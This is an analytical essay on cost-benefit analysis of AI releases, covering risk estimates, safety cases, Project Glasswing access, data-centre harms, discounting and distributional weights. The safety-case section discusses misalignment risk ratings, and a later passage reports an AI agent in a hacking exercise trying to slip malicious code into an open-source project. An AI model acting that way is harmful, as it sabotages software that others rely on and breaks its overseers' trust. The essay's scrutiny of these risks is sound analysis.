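A developer cannot credit a new model with the full $97 billion estimated for AI in general, because users would otherwise keep using an existing model. Suppose the new model is worth 5 percent more to the same people than the best alternative. The release is then worth about $4.9 billion a year to them. If a rival matches the model after three months, the total benefit is only $1.2 billion, about one-eightieth of the estimate for AI in general.

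By the same figures, going without generative AI altogether would cost these users about $8 billion a month, but waiting a month for the new model would cost them $0.4 billion. Delay could do much more harm if the model could help researchers find a treatment sooner, because some patients could die during the extra month. But a developer that makes this argument should name the research and explain why existing models cannot do it. Delay also takes away a smaller share of the model's total benefit if the model would remain useful for years than if a better one would soon replace it.

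Safety measures can reduce a model's benefits even when they don't delay its release. In February Anthropic considered extending its biological safeguards to more of the uses that might help someone make a novel weapon. It worried that this would slow useful life sciences research, and wrote that it was unclear whether any way of reducing the risk to very low levels would pass a cost-benefit test for society. When it later launched Claude Fable 5, it blocked almost all biology queries, which mainly affected biologists. Anthropic says that this allowed it to make the model available to users in other fields.

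Blocking the queries was a reasonable response to uncertainty, because a developer can unblock them later. Outside biologists can also say which projects the block stopped and how much worse the alternatives were, which is easier than estimating the chance of an engineered pandemic.

### Risk limits and safety cases

A fixed limit on risk removes the need to estimate benefits, but somebody still has to estimate the risk. Suppose a regulator set a limit of 1 in 1,000 per decade for a catastrophe from a novel biological weapon. Anthropic's range runs from one-twentieth of that limit to 20 times that limit, so whoever chose the estimate would decide whether the industry had met it. The regulator would also have to divide the limit among developers, because five companies that each reached the limit could together exceed it.

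Like OpenAI's rule, such a limit stops a company from using a new model's greater expected benefits to justify more risk. The company can still revise its risk estimate, so the limit works best when someone else checks the calculation.

Readers of a safety case can dispute each step of the argument without agreeing on a number. Anthropic's August analysis of misaligned models is structured much like a safety case, with eight main claims that feed into an overall rating. This structure let readers find two problems with the overall rating.

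Mowshowitz noticed that Anthropic rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low, while suggesting that its arguments as a whole probably still supported an overall rating of very low. These ratings conflict because the overall risk cannot be lower than the risk from one of its sources. The conflict did not change the result, since Anthropic's final rating was low, but readers could find it only because the company had set out the separate risks.

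The other problem is that one of the three inputs to Anthropic's misalignment formula is missing. For severe, undetected misalignment that affects a model's behaviour widely, *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* finds that the probability is rated very low and the share of harm that safeguards would miss is rated somewhat low, but the harm itself has no rating. Weitzman's argument applies here, because a very low probability multiplied by an enormous loss can be larger than every other term.

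Words like "low" hide this kind of gap, but Ziosi and colleagues warn that risk scores can compress uncertainty and give a false sense of precision, especially when people use them to compare different kinds of risk. A range with an explanation of where it came from would be better than a word or a single figure.

### Do current frameworks imply too much confidence?

In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, part of a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue that developers' safety frameworks ignore risks the developers have failed to imagine. They reviewed five frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published between December 2023 and March 2025. None stated how much remaining risk the company would accept or described a process for assigning probabilities to risks. A company that follows such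 a framework can guard against every danger on its list without knowing the total risk.

Collman and colleagues give Anthropic's treatment of persuasion as one example. In its March 2025 policy, the company wrote that it did not yet understand highly persuasive AI well enough to include it in its commitments. It also promised to make a compelling case that it had not overlooked any threat that posed substantial risk. Collman and colleagues argue that poor understanding is a reason to give a wide estimate, and that leaving the risk out amounts to treating it as negligible.

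One proposal is that developers publish numbers for every source of risk, including the unknown ones. Its proponents point to NASA, which often publishes its estimated chance of catastrophic failure and the level at which it would halt. NASA has tests and flight records, so its numbers deserve more trust than a developer's would. But a developer that goes ahead with a release has already judged the total risk acceptable, so asking for the number behind that judgement does not require it to know more than it already claims to.

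Anthropic's August ranges for biological weapons are the sort of estimate that Collman and colleagues wanted, but it has not published an estimate for the dangers it may have missed. It could start with its own record, since one of the February report's four main ratings turned out to be too low because of the missing biological filters. One in four is a crude estimate of how often a rating misses something important, but it is better than assuming that ratings never do.

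Collman and colleagues also suspect that an honest estimate of the total risk would be unacceptably high, whatever the benefits. The gaps in the frameworks do not establish this, because a company that has not calculated its risk might still be taking a small one.

### Break-even analysis

Break-even analysis calculates the switching value of a probability. If an option has benefits worth B and might cause a loss of L, the two balance when the probability of the loss is

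p* = B / L

For some rules against terrorism, the US Department of Homeland Security could estimate what a rule would cost but not how likely an attack was. Its analysts therefore calculated how much the rule would have to reduce the risk to be worthwhile, and left officials to judge whether it would.

Suppose, for example, that Anthropic's block on biology queries costs $2 billion a year in lost research, and that a novel weapon would do $200 trillion of damage. The block is worthwhile if it lowers the yearly chance of an attack by more than 1 in 100,000. If that chance is 1 in 500, the high end of Anthropic's range, the block needs to remove only about half a percent of the risk. At the low end, 1 in 200,000, even removing all of the risk would not justify the block.

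The break-even point therefore falls inside the range, and whether the block is justified depends on who makes the estimate. If the block cost much less or much more, the developer, METR and a regulator could choose different figures from Anthropic's range and still agree about it. At $10 million a year, removing 1 percent of the danger would justify the block even at the low end. At $1 trillion a year, removing all of the danger would not justify it even at the high end.

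With a cost of $2 billion, multiplying more carefully would not make the estimates agree. Decision-makers could narrow the range by testing how much the model helps experts, or keep the block while they collect that evidence. If they had to decide now, they would be choosing how much risk other people should bear.

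## How harms to particular groups drop out of the total

A cost-benefit total can mislead even when everyone agrees on the probabilities. If a release earns a million people $1,000 each and costs a thousand people $100,000 each, the net gain is $900 million, and the thousand people's losses appear only as a small subtraction. In practice, analysts often count only part of that $100 million loss, or none of it, because of earlier choices, most of them defensible, about scope, averages, prices and dates.

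### Four threats and a societal test

Neither of Anthropic's 2026 Risk Reports covers threats beyond the four in its policy, so neither has a chapter on cyberattacks or lost jobs. In February, Anthropic said it picks threats by looking for large and likely damage, a clear role for AI, and scenarios that fit the historical record. It therefore gives lower priority to attacks that have been rare or have done little damage in the past. It argues that studying a few risks closely produces stronger safeguards than studying many superficially, and that some of those safeguards also help against other risks. Other teams at the company study self-harm, child safety, jobs and cyberattacks.

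That is a good defence of a safety assessment, but it does not support the report's wider conclusion that the company's work passes a societal cost-benefit test, because Anthropic did not limit the benefits in the same way. It counted discounts for nonprofits and tools for genomics researchers, which have little to do with catastrophes, but it did not count losses to translators whose clients switched to Claude. A thousand ransomware attacks that cost $10 million each would do $10 billion of damage, even though none of them would be a catastrophe by itself.

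By August Anthropic was counting its careful handling of Mythos Preview as a benefit, but cybersecurity still had no risk rating of its own. Mowshowitz understands the argument that cyberattacks alone are not catastrophic enough to include, but finds it odd to leave them out. A commentary for security specialists, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), calls cyber the biggest driver of change in Anthropic's report. It also describes the most serious case from the UK AI Security Institute's hacking exercise, in which an agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project it had picked by mistake.

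Anthropic counted such incidents towards its misalignment rating but did not rate the risk that customers would use its models to attack other people. The company could fix much of this problem without writing another chapter, by claiming only that the risks it assessed are low.

### Who got Mythos Preview first

Claude Mythos Preview is very good at finding security flaws in software and working out how to exploit them. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld it from general release and started Project Glasswing, which gave chosen organizations early access so that they could repair their software before attackers got similar tools. According to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, the launch partners were Apple, Google, Microsoft, six other technology companies, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access.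 Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

S&P Global noted that JPMorganChase was the only bank in the first group. GARP (2026), an association of risk managers, quotes the Federal Reserve's vice chair, Michelle Bowman, as saying that banks of all sizes had raised concerns about access. FinDev Gateway (2026), a site on finance for poor households, said it was unclear whether the protection would reach microfinance lenders, mobile money operators and community banks in developing countries, many of which cannot build such defences themselves.

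In June Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including power, water and healthcare providers. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners by how many people an attack could affect is a sensible way to prevent the most harm with limited access, but a lender with 50,000 customers would struggle to qualify, however badly a breach would hurt each of them. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* repeats a list of 14 of the countries, and none is in Africa or Latin America, though the full list may be longer.

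Anthropic's main defence is that the early partners' repairs protect everyone who uses their software. Its May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), gives the example of wolfSSL, a cryptography library on billions of devices. Mythos Preview found a flaw in the library that would have let an attacker set up a convincing fake bank website, and its maintainers fixed it. A small lender in Kenya that uses wolfSSL benefits once it installs the fix. Anthropic also argued that no company yet had safeguards strong enough to release such a model to everyone, so wider access would have helped attackers too.

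The indirect protection depends on someone repairing the flaws, and well-funded organizations did better at this. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, many of whom are volunteers, and they had patched 75. Some asked the company to slow down. Companies using a separate Anthropic tool, with a less capable model, patched more than 2,100 flaws in their own code in three weeks. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without giving details. Anthropic had already addressed part of this complaint, saying that most of the flaws were still within the usual 90 days for a repair and that publishing details sooner would help attackers.

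Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Project Glasswing then had about 200 members, or one for every thousand in need if the total is 200,000. iTnews' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that the company has since widened access in several tiers. An account of Glasswing that gave only the number of flaws found, more than 10,000 among partners in the first month or so, would leave out those still waiting for access.

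Later in June, people outside the United States lost access for a different reason. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that the company disabled both models worldwide and called the order disproportionate. Two weeks later, the government let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners", according to *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (CNA, 2026).

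A national account of that order could leave out a hospital in Brazil that had been using Fable 5. Governments have a reason to count only domestic effects, since they answer to their own voters and know less about effects elsewhere. That reason is weaker for cybersecurity, because an attacker can use a poorly defended computer abroad to reach an American one.

### Small groups inside large averages

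In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so that was roughly 1.2 million people a week. The estimate includes everyone who showed these signs, and the chatbot may have helped many of them. But even if it had handled every one of those conversations badly, a quality score averaged over all users would barely have changed.

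Figures for the whole labour market can also miss harm to one group of workers. For *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied the payroll records of millions of American workers and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13 percent since late 2022 relative to less exposed work. Employment of older people in the same occupations held steady or grew. Yet in October 2025 the Budget Lab at Yale reported no discernible disruption to the US labour market as a whole in the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch.

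Both findings can be true. If young people in exposed occupations make up 1 percent of the workforce, a 13 percent fall in their employment lowers total employment by 0.13 percent, which ordinary monthly changes would hide.

It is less certain that AI caused the fall. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies that had overhired during the pandemic stopped recruiting. Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for shocks that hit all of a firm's staff alike, and they still found the pattern when they left out technology firms. But many employers cut junior hiring first in a downturn, and that control does not remove this effect. Even if AI caused the whole fall, no single release did, so a developer assessing its next model could fairly attribute only a small part of the loss to that model.

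Averages are useful because results for small groups are noisy. If an analyst runs independent tests on 20 unaffected groups, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one group will appear to be harmed. Choosing the groups before looking at the data reduces this problem. Young workers, children and people in a mental health crisis are obvious candidates because researchers already have reasons to worry about them.

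### What people would pay

Economists often price something that nobody sells, such as a lower risk of death, by asking how much people would pay for it. Willingness to pay rises with income. If a rich person would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death and a poor person would pay $100, the method values the rich person's life at $10 million and the poor person's at $1 million.

Economists writing for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change used this reasoning in its 1995 assessment. They valued a life in a rich country at about $1.5 million and one in a poor country at about $150,000, and developing countries protested. US agencies usually avoid the problem at home by using one average figure for every American. Income can still affect the result through other prices. Suppose noise from a data centre lowers nearby house values by 10 percent. An analyst who measures the harm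 by the drop in price will record $100,000 for a $1 million house and $15,000 for a $150,000 house, even though the noise keeps both families awake.

A similar gap appears if an analyst values access to Mythos Preview by what each customer would pay. Anthropic set the price for Glasswing participants at $25 per million input tokens (fragments of text) and $125 per million output tokens. A large bank would pay far more than that to protect itself, while a microfinance lender might not be able to afford it, even if a breach would cost its customers their only savings. The previous section's $97 billion estimate of AI's value to American consumers has the same weakness, because richer users will usually want more money to give up a chatbot.

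Defenders of the method say it respects people's priorities. Someone with little money may reasonably prefer food to a tiny reduction in risk, and a government that made them buy the reduction instead would leave them worse off. This argument is persuasive when the same person bears the risk and pays to reduce it. But when a developer imposes the risk on someone else, how much the victim could pay to avoid it has little to do with how bad the harm is.

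### Data centres and unpaid compensation

People who live near a data centre can be harmed by AI without ever using it. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) describes anger over utility bills, water use and air pollution, and reports that data centres are more likely to be in communities of colour. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) adds land use and local control to the list of voters' concerns.

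On 3 November 2026 the data centre industry lost 40 of 41 local ballot measures in ten states, 21 of them in Ohio. Stanciuc (2026), in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*, reports that the exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects. In Piqua, an Ohio city of 20,000 where Meta plans a $1 billion data centre, residents removed the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed it. In an NBC News exit poll, 76 percent of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community.

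The votes are strong evidence that residents expected to lose, but they do not measure how much. The cost of electricity is easier to study. The independent monitor of PJM, the grid that serves Ohio and all or part of 12 other states, attributed $9.3 billion of the region's costs for reserving power plant capacity in 2025–26 to existing and expected data centres. But researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found in 2025 that growing demand tended to lower average electricity prices in US states, because more customers shared the grid's fixed costs. The effect on a household's bill therefore depends on whether the grid has spare capacity and who pays for new lines and plants.

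None of this would normally appear in the account of a model's release. The developer takes the data centre as given and records only the price it pays for computing. When a town council considers the data centre, nobody knows which models will run there. Because the two decisions are assessed separately, both assessments can leave out the residents' losses.

A project passes the compensation test if the winners could pay the losers, whether or not they do. If Meta's project is worth as much as the company believes, Meta could in principle offer Piqua's residents enough to win them over. In Texas, the public instead subsidises data centres through a sales tax exemption. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, cites a calculation by the watchdog Good Jobs First that the exemption's projected cost is approaching $3.3 billion. An organizer in El Paso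 told Ruddock that rural voters had noticed the same officials closing schools for lack of money. Supporters of such exemptions argue that they bring in investment and jobs that would otherwise go to another state.

Trade gives a rough idea of how much compensation losers receive when nobody has to pay it. In *The China Syndrome*, David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson (2013) compared American areas that faced more and less competition from Chinese imports. For each extra $1,000 of imports per worker, yearly wage income fell by about $549 per adult, while government payments rose by about $58 per person. The country as a whole may well have gained from cheaper goods, but government payments replaced only about a tenth of the wages lost in the areas that faced more competition.

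One defence of ignoring whether losers are compensated is that a society makes thousands of such decisions, so the people who lose from one will gain from others. That works if losses fall more or less at random, but not if the same places keep losing, as Black-led groups in Memphis say is happening with pollution from the data centre of Elon Musk's company xAI.

### Harms described only in words

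Some harms are described in the final document but not counted in its total. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that the rules would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of a typical high-risk system worth about €170,000. But it described mostly in words how the rules would benefit people whom such a system might wrongly reject for a job or a loan.

The Commission had a fair reason not to put a price on discrimination. Nobody has a credible one, and an invented price could do more damage than none because readers would add it to the other figures. But the Commission could have counted the people affected, which is what the UK government recommends for effects without a price. It could have estimated how many people apply for jobs through such systems and how many would be wrongly rejected at a given error rate. A decision-maker can weigh, say, 50,000 wrongly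 rejected applicants against a sum of money more easily than "risks to fundamental rights".

### Harms that arrive later

Discounting reduces the value assigned to every future effect, so it matters most to people whose losses come late. The table shows the discounted value of $1 billion of future harm at three yearly rates.

| Discount rate | In 10 years | In 30 years | In 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
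| 2% | $820 million | $552 million | $138 million |
| 3% | $744 million | $412 million | $52 million |
| 7% | $508 million | $131 million | $1 million |

In 2003, the US government told agencies to use discount rates of 3 and 7 percent. It replaced these with 2 percent in 2023, and President Trump restored the old guidance in January 2025. That last change cut the weight of a harm 30 years away by between a quarter and three quarters, though no one had learned anything new about the harm.

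Gas turbines at a data centre are an AI example, since the carbon dioxide they emit will do damage for generations. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency estimated the harm from one tonne emitted in 2020 at $120 with a discount rate of 2.5 percent, $190 at 2 percent and $340 at 1.5 percent, so lowering the rate by one percentage point nearly triples the estimate.

The first of the two main arguments for discounting is that money can grow. If investments return 7 percent, $131 million set aside today will be worth $1 billion in 30 years, enough to pay for the harm. This is the compensation argument again, and the victims benefit only if somebody actually sets the money aside and money can repair their loss.

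The second is that people in the future will probably be richer, so a dollar will matter less to them. Economists write the rate as

r = δ + ηg

where δ covers impatience and the chance that some disaster makes the future effects irrelevant, g is the growth of income per person, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses importance as people get richer. Britain's 3.5 percent traditionally consists of 1.5 percent for δ and 2 percent for growth, with η equal to 1. But g is an average. If a release harms people whose incomes will not grow, such as workers whose skills AI has made worthless, the second part of the rate does not apply to them. At 1.5 percent, $1 billion of harm in 30 years counts as $640 million, compared with $356 million at the standard rate. Using a lower rate for δ would also make sense when the disaster that δ allows for is one the release might cause.

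The reductions multiply when several of these choices apply to the same harm. Suppose a release will do $8 billion of harm, all of it in 30 years. If the analysis excludes the half that falls on people abroad, and the analyst can price only half of the rest, $2 billion remains. A 3 percent discount rate reduces that to about $0.8 billion. A reviewer who checked the arithmetic would find no error, so they would have to ask separately who bears the other $7.2 billion.

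## Whether losses to poorer people should count for more

A cost-benefit analysis normally counts a dollar lost by a cleaner as equal to a dollar gained by a surgeon, even when it includes every loss. In *Introduction to Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2008), the economist Arnold Harberger predicts that nearly everyone would say an extra dollar does more good for a poor person than for a rich one, though he is one of the best-known opponents of building that belief into the analysis.

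The premise, which economists call the diminishing marginal utility of income, is that an extra dollar adds less to people's well-being the richer they are. Analysts can apply it by multiplying each gain or loss by a distributional weight, a number that falls as the affected person's income rises. Weighting can turn a release's net benefit into a net cost, so whoever sets the weights has a large say in the decision.

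### The formula and one release

The usual weight for a person with income y is

w = (y<sub>ref</sub> / y)<sup>ε</sup>

where y<sub>ref</sub> is a reference income, normally the national median, and the power ε sets how quickly a dollar loses importance as income rises. At a power of 0, every dollar counts equally. At a power of 1, a dollar counts half as much for someone with twice the income, and at 1.4 it counts only 38 percent as much.

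Suppose a release makes 10 million people who earn $100,000 better off by $100 each, and 1 million people who earn $20,000 worse off by $300 each. The reference income is $50,000.

| Power | Weight at $100,000 | Weight at $20,000 | Weighted gains | Weighted losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | $1,000 million | $300 million | +$700 million |
| 0.75 | 0.59 | 1.99 | $595 million | $596 million | about 0 |
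| 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | $500 million | $750 million | −$250 million |
| 1.3 | 0.41 | 3.29 | $406 million | $987 million | −$581 million |
| 1.4 | 0.38 | 3.61 | $379 million | $1,082 million | −$703 million |

Without weights the release gains $700 million, and with a power of 1.4 it loses about the same amount. The gain becomes a loss at a power of about 0.75, so two people who disagree about whether the power should be 1 or 1.4 can still agree to reject the release.

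An analyst can get the same reversal without the formula by measuring gains and losses against each person's income instead of in dollars. Each winner gains about nine hours' income, and each loser loses five and a half days' income. In total, the winners gain 10,000 years of income and the losers lose 15,000. This is the same as using a power of 1. An analyst who adds up dollars has therefore also chosen a power, zero, but will rarely mention it.

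The reference income affects the size of the total but not its sign. At a power of 1.4, using $100,000 instead of $50,000 would make every weight 2.6 times larger, and the loss would appear to be $1.9 billion. That figure is not comparable with an unweighted cost from another account, because the two are in different units.

### What Britain and the United States use now

The British government recommends a power of 1.3, which HM Treasury took from a review of international evidence. Its analysts adjust household incomes for the number of people they support, since $20,000 goes further for a single person than for a family of four. They then compare the median income of the affected group with the national median. When they use weights, they must also show the unweighted result. The housing ministry, MHCLG, considers weights most relevant to policies that mainly benefit people on low incomes,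 and wants decision-makers to know what judgement went into setting the weights.

The evidence does not support a single number. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* lists estimates of 1.0, 1.3 and 1.5 for a nearly identical quantity, the η in the discount rate formula, and uses 1.0. The government therefore treats a dollar as losing importance faster when it compares rich and poor people today than when it compares people today with their richer descendants. In the example, the release is a net loss at all of these figures, because they are above the break-even power of 0.75. But if each loser lost $150 instead of $300, the release would have a net gain of $125 million at a power of 1.0 and a net loss of $88 million at 1.3.

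Some estimates also reflect earlier political choices. One common technique infers the power from how steeply income tax rises, but that mostly measures how much redistribution past governments wanted. Other techniques use surveys of life satisfaction or people's willingness to insure against losses. The OECD's *Distribution and cost-benefit analysis* concludes that there is no easy answer to what the weights should be.

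In November 2023, the White House budget office allowed agencies to use weights with a power of 1.4, through Circular A-4 (on regulation) and Circular A-94 (on other federal programmes). Adler (2016), in *Benefit–Cost Analysis and Distributional Weights*, found that US agencies had rarely if ever used weights, and that the 2003 edition of Circular A-4 did not mention them. Every past president of the Society for Benefit-Cost Analysis opposed the 2023 proposal to allow weights.

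The change lasted less than a year and a half. The White House's *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), an executive order issued that January, required the budget office to revoke the new Circular A-4 and reinstate the 2003 edition. In April the budget director, Russell Vought, replaced the new Circular A-94 with its 1992 text in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025). Official guidance therefore includes weights in Britain but not in the United States, and neither country's guidance applies to a company deciding whether to release a model.

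Deaths need separate treatment in either country. In the previous section's example, a rich person would pay ten times as much as a poor person to avoid the same risk of death. If the rich person also earns ten times as much, weighting at a power of 1 makes the two lives count equally. But US agencies already use one average value for every life, and weighting that average at a power of 1.4 would make the poor person's life count 25 times as much as the rich person's. The 2023 guidance avoided this by exempting risks of death from the weights. An account of an AI release could do the same and still apply the weights to fraud, lost wages and higher bills.

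### Adler's case for weights

Matthew Adler, a law professor at Duke University, argues for weights on the grounds that if a cost-benefit analysis is meant to measure people's well-being, a dollar total is only a rough substitute, and weights make it a better one. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Distributional Weights* (2013), he starts from a social welfare function, a rule that ranks outcomes by everyone's well-being. The simplest version adds up well-being, and weights based on diminishing marginal utility approximate it.

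Another question is whether a gain in well-being should count for more when it goes to someone badly off. In one of Adler's examples, a policy raises Jim's well-being from 10 to 11 and lowers Sue's from 30 to 25. The policy fails under a rule that adds up well-being, because the total falls from 40 to 36. It passes under a rule that gives enough extra priority to the worse off, because Jim starts with much less than Sue.

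This extra priority is harder to defend with evidence. Studies can give some evidence about how much a dollar helps Jim, but they can't show how much his well-being should matter compared with Sue's. *Distributional Weighting and Welfare/Equity Tradeoffs* (2023) recommends weights that reflect only the diminishing value of money, not concerns about how well-being is distributed. That limit is sensible for an official analyst, and it makes a weighted account easier to defend to someone who doesn't care about equality for its own sake.

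Adler dismisses the objection that analysts cannot find out who gains and who loses, arguing that modern data and economic models allow at least rough predictions. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) also argues that weighting is workable in government. Weighting would be harder for an AI developer such as OpenAI, which knows who its customers are but has little idea what the victims of a fraud committed with ChatGPT earn.

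### Harberger on waste

Harberger's main objection, first made in 1978, is that weighting would justify very wasteful projects. In a later example, a project brings benefits of 500 to poor people and costs richer people 1,000. With weights of 1.5 for the poor and 0.5 for the rich, the benefits count as 750 and the costs as 500, so the project passes even though its unweighted costs are twice its benefits.

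The power of 1.4 allows far more waste than that, because it makes a dollar count 9.5 times as much for someone on $20,000 as for someone on $100,000. A project could take $9 from the richer person, give $1 to the poorer one, lose the other $8, and still pass.

If the government could transfer money to the poor without loss, it should do that instead of the project. Harberger accepts that such transfers are rare, and considers a case where a third of the money collected is lost to administration and weaker incentives to work. Taking $1.50 from the rich would then deliver $1 to the poor. A project may be worth approving for its effect on the poor only if it costs the rich less than $1.50 for each $1 the poor gain, however heavily those gains are weighted.

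Adler replies that Harberger measures waste without weights, which is the method supporters of weights reject. This answers the charge that the project destroys value. It does not answer the comparison with cash, because a supporter of weights should also prefer a cheaper way to get $1 to the same people, if one exists.

Harberger also objected that the same weights could justify an income tax whose marginal rates fall as income rises, which many people would think unfair. Richard Layard pointed out in *On the Use of Distributional Weights in Social Cost-Benefit Analysis* (1980) that Harberger was then criticizing weights for redistributing both too much and too little. Even with falling marginal rates, the share of income that people pay in tax can still rise with income, so the result is less odd than it sounds. Adler is willing to accept it because he is committed to a way of judging policies,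 not to any particular tax.

### Leaving redistribution to taxes

The comparison with cash led to a more general argument. In *The Efficiency of the Legal System Versus the Income Tax* (1993), Kaplow and Shavell argue that governments should choose legal rules for their efficiency and redistribute through the income tax. A rule that favours the poor discourages people from earning more, just as a tax does, because they lose its benefits as they get richer. It also distorts the behaviour it governs. The income tax avoids this second distortion, so it can redistribute the same amount with less economic harm. Their 1994 article, *Why the Legal System Is Less Efficient than the Income Tax*, became the standard reference for this view.

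In the worked example, the government would allow the release and tax each of the 10 million winners $48. If a third of the money disappeared, $320 million would remain, enough to pay each loser $320. Each loser would end up $20 ahead and each winner $52 ahead, so everyone would be better off than if the developer had withheld the model.

However, an income tax cannot single out the people a release harms. It can take money from people on $100,000 and give it to people on $20,000, but it does not distinguish a translator who lost work to the model from a cleaner on the same income who lost nothing. If the government spread $320 million over 10 million people on low incomes, each would get $32 and the translators would still be $268 worse off. The argument therefore applies to inequality between income groups, and much less to losses that fall on a small group.

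*Optimal Redistribution via Income Taxation and Market Design* (2025) also narrows the conditions under which taxes are enough. It shows that a government should leave markets for goods alone if people's differing tastes do not affect how much an extra dollar is worth to them, do not affect how much society cares about them, and are unrelated to their earning ability. If any of these conditions fails, intervening in the market can be part of the best policy.

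Craig, Lloyd and Moore (2025), in *Do Distributional Concerns Justify Lower Environmental Taxes?*, reach a similar result for pollution taxes. If rich and poor people have the same tastes and buy different things only because of their incomes, the best tax equals the damage done, even if the tax falls mainly on the poor. If their tastes differ, the best tax no longer equals the damage. The same distinction would matter for AI. Suppose poorer people used chatbots more for medical advice. The argument for leaving redistribution to the income tax would be stronger if they did so only because they could not afford a doctor than if they preferred chatbots at any income.

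Zachary Liscow, a law professor at Yale, argued in *Is Efficiency Biased?* (2018) that efficient rules tend to favour rich people because they will pay more for what they want, and that in practice legislatures often fail to adjust taxes to compensate. The small payments that reached the American areas hit hardest by Chinese imports fit his account.

Kaplow and Shavell's supporters can answer that a legislature which does not want more redistribution may also undo the effect of giving poorer people's losses more weight, by cutting benefits or lowering taxes on the rich. That may happen with large programmes, but Congress seems very unlikely to change the tax code because one model's release favoured software engineers over translators. The people who lose from such a release will probably keep bearing the loss.

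### A decider that cannot tax

A developer cannot tax the people who gain from a release to compensate those who lose. If Anthropic approves a release because its unweighted benefits exceed its costs, and expects taxes to compensate the losers, it is relying on legislatures in every country where the losers live. Kaplow and Shavell's argument is meant for a government that can change both the rule and the tax, so it gives a company no reason to assume that someone else will compensate the losers.

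The argument about incentives is also weaker for a single company. Nobody will turn down a promotion because Anthropic gave less weight to high earners' gains in one release decision. If every developer did this for every product, it would begin to work like a tax on high incomes.

Harberger's comparison with cash still applies, because a developer can make payments. Withholding the model in the example costs the winners $1 billion to spare the losers $300 million. The developer could instead add $48 to each winner's bill and spend the money on finding and paying the losers, with the same result as the tax. If it can do that, withholding the model is wasteful. Weights are most useful when the developer cannot work out who the losers are, because it then has to weigh one group's benefits against another's uncompensated losses.

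The disagreement is sharpest when the losers live abroad. No tax authority covers both an engineer in California and a call-centre worker in Manila, so the case for leaving compensation to taxes is weakest here. But the weights also become very large. With a reference income of $50,000 and a power of 1.4, a dollar lost by someone who earns $2,000 a year counts as $91. A developer that applied these weights literally might have to withhold a model that earned Americans billions because it cost people in poor countries a few dollars each, even though sending those people money would help them far more.

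### Other ways to protect the losers

A developer or government that rejects weights can still report gains and losses by group. Susan Dudley, who ran the White House office that reviews draft rules, recommends this in *Distributional Regulatory Impact Analysis*. She would let policymakers decide how to trade total gains against a more equal division. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Distributional Weights Should Be Dropped from the Draft Circular A-4* adds that weights hide a value judgement inside a number that looks scientific, and that publishing weighted and unweighted totals together could confuse the public. But an unweighted total hides a value judgement too, and readers are better able to notice it when they see both totals and the power used to set the weights than when they see only one total.

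Reporting by group has been official US policy for years, with poor results. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Proposed update to federal cost benefit analysis guidelines* notes that the 2003 Circular A-4 tells agencies to describe separately how benefits and costs fall on groups of particular concern. *Attention to Distribution in U.S. Regulatory Analysis* (2016) examined several major analyses and found little such information. When agencies did look at distribution, they often covered who would be healthier but not who would pay. A developer that isn't required to report this information will probably report even less.

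A post on Notice & Comment, a blog about administrative law, suggests checking whether the same groups keep losing across many regulations. An AI developer could do the same across its releases, keeping a running record that would show cumulative losses a report on a single release can't. Three releases that each cut translators' income by 5 percent would look minor one at a time, but together they would cut it by about 14 percent.

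Harberger's alternative is to count what the rest of society would pay to see poor people better fed, housed or educated. He tells his classes about a miserable student who asks his father to stop paying $50,000 a year for Yale and send him to a tropical island for less than $20,000. The student might be happier there, but few fathers would pay. Similarly, taxpayers often prefer funding schools and medicine to giving cash. Under this approach, the analysis would add an extra benefit for a model that helped poor children learn to read, but not for one that saved their parents $10 on entertainment. Somebody would still have to estimate how much the public would pay.

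Paying people for their losses is the most direct way to protect them, and it works best when someone can list who they are. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit by authors whose work it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The parties could identify whom to pay because the books had titles, publishers and registered owners. But the money was for the piracy, and authors had no similar claim for income they might lose to AI-written books, because the judge had ruled that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use.

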